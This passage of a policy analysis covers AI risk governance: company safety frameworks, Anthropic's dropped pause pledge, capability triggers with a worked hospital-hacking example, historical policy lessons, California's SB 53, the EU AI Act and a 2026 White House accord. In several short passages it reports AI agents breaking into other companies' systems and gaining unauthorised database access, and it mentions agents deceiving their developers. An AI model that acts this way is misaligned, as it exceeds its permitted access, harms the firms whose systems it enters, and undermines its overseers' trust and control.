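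Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and twelve published or updated one in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, many of the actions in these frameworks are if-then commitments, but the responses differ widely. At the highest level of risk, OpenAI's framework called for halting development until safeguards met a set standard, Meta's called for stopping development, and Microsoft's called for further review and mitigation.

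Some of these commitments have changed what companies did. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, as Bommasani and colleagues describe in the California report. That is a low standard of proof, but a sensible one for safeguards that still let the company release the model.

It is much harder to say how well the frameworks work overall. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks, unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, seldom set numerical limits on risk, and that no standardised outside audits exist. Most frameworks also lack an independent checker. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some much better than others.

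#### Anthropic's decision on pausing

A company gives up far more by promising to pause than by promising to add safeguards. Anthropic's original 2023 policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that unilateral commitment (Anthropic, 2026).

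Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic replaced the pause with more flexible responses. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains a safety roadmap, risk reports with provision for outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry.

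Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, since companies did add safeguards in 2025 when their frameworks called for them. But an official shouldn't rely on a company to stop alone while its rivals continue. If Anthropic's explanation is sincere, other companies in its position would probably act as it did. A commitment to pause would be more credible if it also bound competitors, or if a regulator could enforce it.

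GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Legislators who build on these frameworks need to decide whether a company may rewrite its own thresholds. If it may, the law can require the company to publish a promise but can't stop it from weakening that promise later.

### RAND's indicators and its warning

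Governments also need their own indicators. Sarma and colleagues suggest five, each linked to one of the questions that divide experts.

| Indicator | What to watch | What it would help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Scores on tests designed so that memorising doesn't help | Whether current methods are enough for AGI |
| Automation of AI research | The share of research and engineering that AI largely does | Whether AI will greatly speed up its own development |
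| Economic use | Productivity, and adoption beyond pilot projects | How fast AI spreads |
| Investment in computing power | The cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still bring gains | Whether returns are diminishing |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests in cybersecurity, biology and autonomous operation | Whether AI can carry out dangerous tasks as well as describe them |

The Federation of American Scientists lists capability-based definitions among its policy options. These could also serve as signposts, because scores on academic benchmarks are a poor guide to strategic risk.

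Sarma and colleagues also give two examples of developments that should make officials reconsider long timelines. One is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both may be very close. At the recent rate, METR's time horizon would reach two working weeks by March 2027, and by Anthropic's own measure Claude already led about a quarter of the company's model research and development in August. Neither trigger is defined precisely enough to tell whether it has been met. The first doesn't specify how often the AI must succeed, and research that Claude "led" may not be the same as research it "substantially automated".

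Sarma and colleagues suggest these triggers but warn against letting indicators set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams, reached the top of benchmarks meant to last for years and gained users very quickly, but no single milestone dramatically changed policy. They think this is partly because thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people dispute their importance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They would use the indicators to organise regular assessments instead.

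The warning is reasonable, but governments hadn't generally tied those earlier milestones to any response. The record therefore shows that milestones don't change policy by themselves, but it doesn't show that a trigger agreed in advance would fail. A compromise is for the trigger to require a named body to decide within a fixed time, with a temporary measure taking effect if it doesn't.

### A worked trigger

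Suppose a government fears that AI agents will soon be able to break into hospital networks without human help. It builds 100 replica networks with realistic defences, and its testing institute has each new leading model attack them. Officials decide the danger will be unacceptable once a model can break into a quarter of the replicas. All the figures in this example are invented.

A trigger set at 25 networks would come too late, because the government needs a month to put its response into effect and AI will improve in the meantime. Suppose the odds of a successful attack double every four months. At a success rate of 25%, the odds are one to three, so a month earlier they are

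(1/3) / 2^(1/4) ≈ 0.28, which is a success rate of 22%

The trigger also has to allow for chance. A model with a true success rate of 22% will sometimes succeed fewer than 22 times in 100 attempts. If the trigger is 16 successes, the test will catch such a model about 95% of the time. A much weaker model, with a true rate of 10%, would set it off about 4% of the time. With a trigger of 25, the test would miss a model exactly at the danger level 46% of the time.

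| Part of the trigger | What the government specifies |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How many of the 100 replica networks a model breaks into without human help |
| Data source | Private tests by the government's institute, with legal access to each leading model before release |
| Threshold | 16 networks |
| Margin for error | The danger level is 25, and the gap allows for luck and a month of progress |
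| Lead time | One month, with the legal powers and staff already in place |
| Responsible body | The national cybersecurity agency, which must decide within seven days and publish its reasons |
| Response | For 90 days, the company may release the model only to vetted defenders while hospitals fix the flaws it found. This also takes effect if the agency misses its deadline |
| Expiry and reversal | The restriction ends after 90 days unless a new test justifies renewal, and earlier if two tests in a row give fewer than eight successes. The power itself expires after three years unless the legislature renews it |

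The calculation treats the 100 attempts as independent. If many of the networks share a flaw, results will vary more and the margin should be wider. It should also be wider if criminals could give the model better tools or more time than the testers did.

The institute should also have skilled people attack the same networks without the model, to measure how much risk the model adds. If ordinary criminals can already get into 60 of the 100, a model that gets into 16 may add little, unless it makes attacks much cheaper. It might then be better to spend more on hospital security.

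### How triggers fail

A trigger stops being useful if its test becomes too easy. When researchers introduced MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and the test has since become much less useful for telling leading models apart. In one study, GPT-4 also guessed missing answer options from MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the test during training. At the end of 2025, xAI still based its thresholds on public benchmarks. In the hospital example, the institute would keep its networks secret and regularly replace some of them with harder ones.

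People can also move the threshold when AI reaches it. Sometimes they have a good reason, such as new evidence that the ability is less dangerous than feared. But a company or minister who wants a model released can always find one. One protection is to apply a new threshold only to models that testers haven't yet examined, and to have someone with no stake in the release approve the change. This is more important when policies are revised often. Anthropic, for example, had replaced version 3.0 of its policy with version 3.3 by the end of May 2026.

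A trigger that relies on company data can fail because the company controls what outsiders see. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the contributing mathematicians didn't learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard differed substantially from the one it released. Legal access for government testers would help, but the hospital trigger applies only when a company is about to release a model, so a company could use a more dangerous model internally for months without setting it off. The government might therefore also require a test before internal use.

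Slow responses are harder to fix. If the government in the example needed six months instead of one, it would have to start when the true success rate was about 10.5%. To catch that reliably, it would need a trigger of six successes in 100 attempts, and a model with a true rate of 5% would reach that trigger in 38% of tests. If it first had to pass a law, and that took 18 months, it would have to act at a rate of about 1.5%, which is hard to tell from zero in 100 attempts. Preparing the response in advance therefore reduces false alarms as well as delay. Frequent tests matter for the same reason. With the odds doubling every four months, an annual test could find a success rate of 4% one year and 25% the next.

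Finally, a rule may have no process for repeal. A law that applies above a fixed amount of training computation could become outdated as developers get more ability from the computing power that models use while answering. It would then miss some dangerous models and still burden harmless ones. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace the measure as well as adjust the threshold.

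Expiry dates prevent outdated rules from lasting forever, but a busy or divided legislature may let a useful rule lapse. Expiry dates suit restrictions better than the testing and reporting requirements that provide the evidence for renewal. If both expired together, the government would lose the restriction and the best way to find out whether it was still needed.

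## Recognising underreaction and overcorrection in real decisions

Most past decisions about dangerous technologies had no trigger or expiry date, so officials who want to learn from them need another way to judge them. Judging them by their outcomes often gives the wrong answer. Suppose a threat has a 10% chance of being real and would do 100 units of harm, and a measure that costs 5 units would prevent all of it. The expected benefit is 10 units, so the measure is worth buying, but nine times out of ten the threat won't be real and the measure will look like a waste of money.

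A fairer review considers what officials knew at the time, including what they could have found out cheaply.

| Test | Sign of underreaction | Sign of overcorrection |
|---|---|---|
| Was the threat plausible and serious? | Officials had credible evidence and set it aside | Officials acted on a scenario with little evidence behind it |
| Were cheap preparations available? | They skipped them | They went straight to costly measures |
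| Did the measure fit the threat? | It was too weak or too late to work | It mostly burdened activities that posed little danger |
| Could they reverse it? | Delay allowed permanent damage | The measure outlasted the reasons for it |
| Did they count the costs? | They counted only the cost of acting | They counted only the cost of disaster |

One law can show both errors. It might burden hospitals that use harmless software and still leave the most dangerous models alone.

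### COVID-19 in early 2020

On 24 January 2020, the Lancet published a study of the first 41 patients in Wuhan hospitals, six of whom had died. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency six days later. Britain announced its first lockdown on 23 March.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's November 2025 report on political decision-making called the response "too little, too late". It cited modelling in which locking down a week earlier led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. A week matters that much because infections that double every three or four days grow three- to fivefold in seven days.

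This was an underreaction by the tests above. The threat was credible by the end of January, and the government could have expanded testing and ordered protective equipment in February at modest cost. The Inquiry also thought that earlier, lighter measures might have made a full lockdown unnecessary, so reacting too little at first may have led to harsher restrictions later.

Critics of lockdowns dispute the modelling. They argue that many people were already staying at home before the order, and that the government gave too little weight to lost schooling and other harms. These are serious objections to the lockdown, but they don't excuse the lack of preparation in February.

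The comparison between an epidemic and AI is weaker than it looks. Every infection is a potential harm, so doubling infections roughly doubles the damage to come, but we don't know how the harm from AI changes when METR's time horizon doubles. Health officials also knew from earlier epidemics that keeping people apart slows a virus, whereas nobody has experience of containing an AGI.

### The year-2000 computer problem

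Many older programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers knew the exact date of the threat and could set a computer's clock forward to see what failed. In 1999 the US Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the problem. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

One explanation is that the repairs worked. Some systems that still had the fault did fail. A laboratory computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

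The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the Y2K spending was unnecessary, because countries, schools and small firms that had done little also had few problems. Defenders reply that these latecomers benefited from other people's repairs, since software companies sent corrected versions to all their customers.

Both sides may be right about different systems. Checking a power station or a hospital laboratory in advance cost far less than a failure would have. For an office spreadsheet, waiting and repairing whatever broke would often have been cheaper. The decision to prepare was sound, but some organisations probably applied the same expensive checks to everything.

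AGI has no fixed arrival date, and engineers can't test for it by setting a clock forward, as they did for Y2K. Waiting for a failure before acting is also a poor policy if society might not recover from the first one.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

For over five years from late 1998, the EU approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops. Caution was defensible at first because a new gene could in principle introduce an allergen or spread to wild plants, and the mad cow disease crisis had recently shown that official reassurances about food could be wrong.

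The evidence then improved, but the policy changed much less. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 EU-funded research projects spanning 25 years and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. Yet in 2015 the EU allowed its members to ban cultivation without new evidence of risk, and more than half did. Restrictions that persist after the original concern has weakened are a sign of overcorrection.

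Researchers disagree about how much Europe lost as a result. Klümper and Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies from around the world and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37% on average. But the US National Academies found in 2016 that GM crops hadn't noticeably sped up the growth of American yields, and that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem. European voters may also have been willing to give up some output for food they trusted, which is a legitimate choice if they know how much they are giving up.

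The main lesson for AI is to decide in advance what evidence would end a precaution. The analogy with crops doesn't hold for the size and speed of the danger. A harmful crop would probably spread over several growing seasons, and it can't copy itself over the internet or help design its successor. Researchers also had decades to study much the same crops, while AI companies replace their models every few months.

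### California's veto and its later law

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the AI safety bill from the previous section. It would have required developers to give their safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have let the attorney general hold developers liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Linklaters' *A delicate balance* reports OpenAI's objection that the bill would stifle innovation and drive talent out of the state.

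In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Governor Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he wanted a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, and he thought SB 1047 focused too much on a model's size. He didn't say when AI might become dangerous, but his position makes sense only if California could safely spend a year or so gathering evidence. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, Legal Dive reported.

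Newsom did use the time. He convened the expert group that wrote the California report, and Wiener then based a narrower bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. Newsom signed it in September 2025. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes its main requirements:

- Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
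- They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.
- Developers of any size that pass the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
- The law protects certain employees who report dangers.

Each company sets its own risk thresholds. Legislators had also removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

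Anthropic, labour groups and AI safety groups supported California's SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments.

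Since the law passed, the case has shifted from gathering evidence to acting on it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that several risks that were hypothetical at the time are now documented. AI models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

SB 53 may not capture many such incidents. By the committee's description, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed. A company whose AI agent broke into another firm's network without injuring anyone might not have to report it, unless the damage was catastrophic or the agent had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. This is a serious gap in a law meant to produce evidence. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure it gets enough information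 about serious incidents.

The veto looks reasonable when judged by reversibility, since California had a replacement law within a year. Nobody can tell whether SB 1047 would have prevented any of the incidents of 2026, so it is too early to call the veto an underreaction. The state's first annual report on critical incidents is due from January 2027, along with recommendations on whether to change the law's thresholds. An empty report could mean either that little had happened or that the law defined critical incidents too narrowly.

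### The EU AI Act and its postponement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT. Most of its rules for "high-risk" AI cover uses that already exist, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. The Commission's *AI Act* page justifies these rules on the grounds that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, so they can't easily tell whether it treated them unfairly. That argument doesn't depend on when, or whether, AGI arrives. Legislators later added a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025.

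The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for standalone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), one reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard had appeared by October 2026.

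The EU therefore postponed the rules because it had set a date for companies to comply before it could tell them in detail how, not because it had learned that AI was safer or AGI further away. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the original deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that had waited saved money. That may encourage more companies to wait next time.

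Supporters presented the amendment as a way to simplify the rules and protect European competitiveness. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo disagrees in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic because they postpone the excessive demands without removing them. The delay also leaves people with less protection. If a hiring system wrongly rejects someone in 2027, that person will have to rely on older laws, which the Commission itself considers insufficient.

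Whether the Act overcorrects depends on the part. A company can face significant paperwork for a modest hiring tool, while the Act's rules for general-purpose models address a danger that has grown since 2021. In its AI Continent Action Plan, which Negele and colleagues quote, the Commission anticipates that the next generation of leading models could be a leap towards AGI. If that is right, some high-risk duties will start only after AI has changed greatly, and officials should check now whether the Act's categories will still fit.

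### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Later statements name SpaceX in place of xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the accord is about AI in general, despite its name.

The accord came after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI from accessing systems in unintended ways. These promises concern dangers that already exist, so justifying the accord doesn't require a forecast of AGI.

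It originally set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed to the deadlines below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own safety team to keep watch on its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
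| End of 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members check that it is keeping the accord |

None of these deadlines had passed as of 6 December. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" hold board reviews.

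The signatories disagree about how much the accord achieves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The accord mentions possible future laws, so the government can still go further.

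The accord does well on cost, speed and reversibility. If it fails, it will probably be because it is too weak for the threat. Its advantage over earlier voluntary promises is that six competitors have agreed to the same dates, so hiring an auditor doesn't put a company behind the others. It also moves much faster than California's legislators had planned, since the audits they removed from SB 53 would not have started until 2030.

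By February, officials should be able to see whether the companies met the deadlines. They will learn more from what the auditors can examine, who chooses the auditors, and whether anyone outside the companies reads the findings.

### What researchers have measured about the cost of rules

We don't yet have good evidence of how any of these policies affects innovation. The EU's high-risk rules haven't started, SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and the accord's first deadlines are still ahead.

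The available figures for the AI Act are mostly forecasts. The Commission estimates that complying will add €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems, according to Mills (2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). A company with five such systems would pay about €119,000 to €202,000, which is a lot for a start-up. The estimate doesn't cover products that companies decide not to build.

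Cost forecasts can grow as people repeat them. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, whose work for the Commission had supplied the underlying costs, objected that most AI systems wouldn't incur those costs and that many firms already did some of what the law required.

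The evidence is better for the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that about a third of available apps left after the law took effect, while the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been intrusive or hardly used, so consumers probably lost less than you would expect from the number that left. Demirer and colleagues (2024) compared European firms with similar American ones and found that the law led the Europeans to store 26% less data and do 15% less computing. The comparison with American firms makes this fairly strong evidence that the GDPR changed how firms work, but reducing data use was partly the law's purpose.

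Thresholds can themselves cause harm. French firms face extra labour rules once they have 50 employees, and Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) estimated that these rules reduce innovation across the economy by about 5%, partly because firms just below the threshold have less reason to grow. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a similar worry that companies will stay just under SB 53's limits. That effect is likely to be much smaller, because publishing a safety plan costs little for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a developer could avoid the computing threshold only by not building the largest models.

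Europe's weak position in AI is also poor evidence that the AI Act has held it back. Negele and colleagues put European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. They consider data regulation a constraint on these companies, but they also find that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, attracts a small share of AI funding and pays much more for electricity than the United States. Most of these problems would remain if the EU repealed the Act.

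These studies support taking compliance costs seriously, especially for small firms, but an official can't use them to estimate how much innovation a particular AI law would prevent. They also contain little evidence on how much harm the rules prevented, so they don't show whether a law was worth its cost. The postponement gives the EU a chance to get better evidence. Researchers have until December 2027 to record how many start-ups make hiring or credit software in Europe, what they spend on compliance and how often their systems make unfair decisions. They could then compare the changes after the rules begin with those in a country without such rules.
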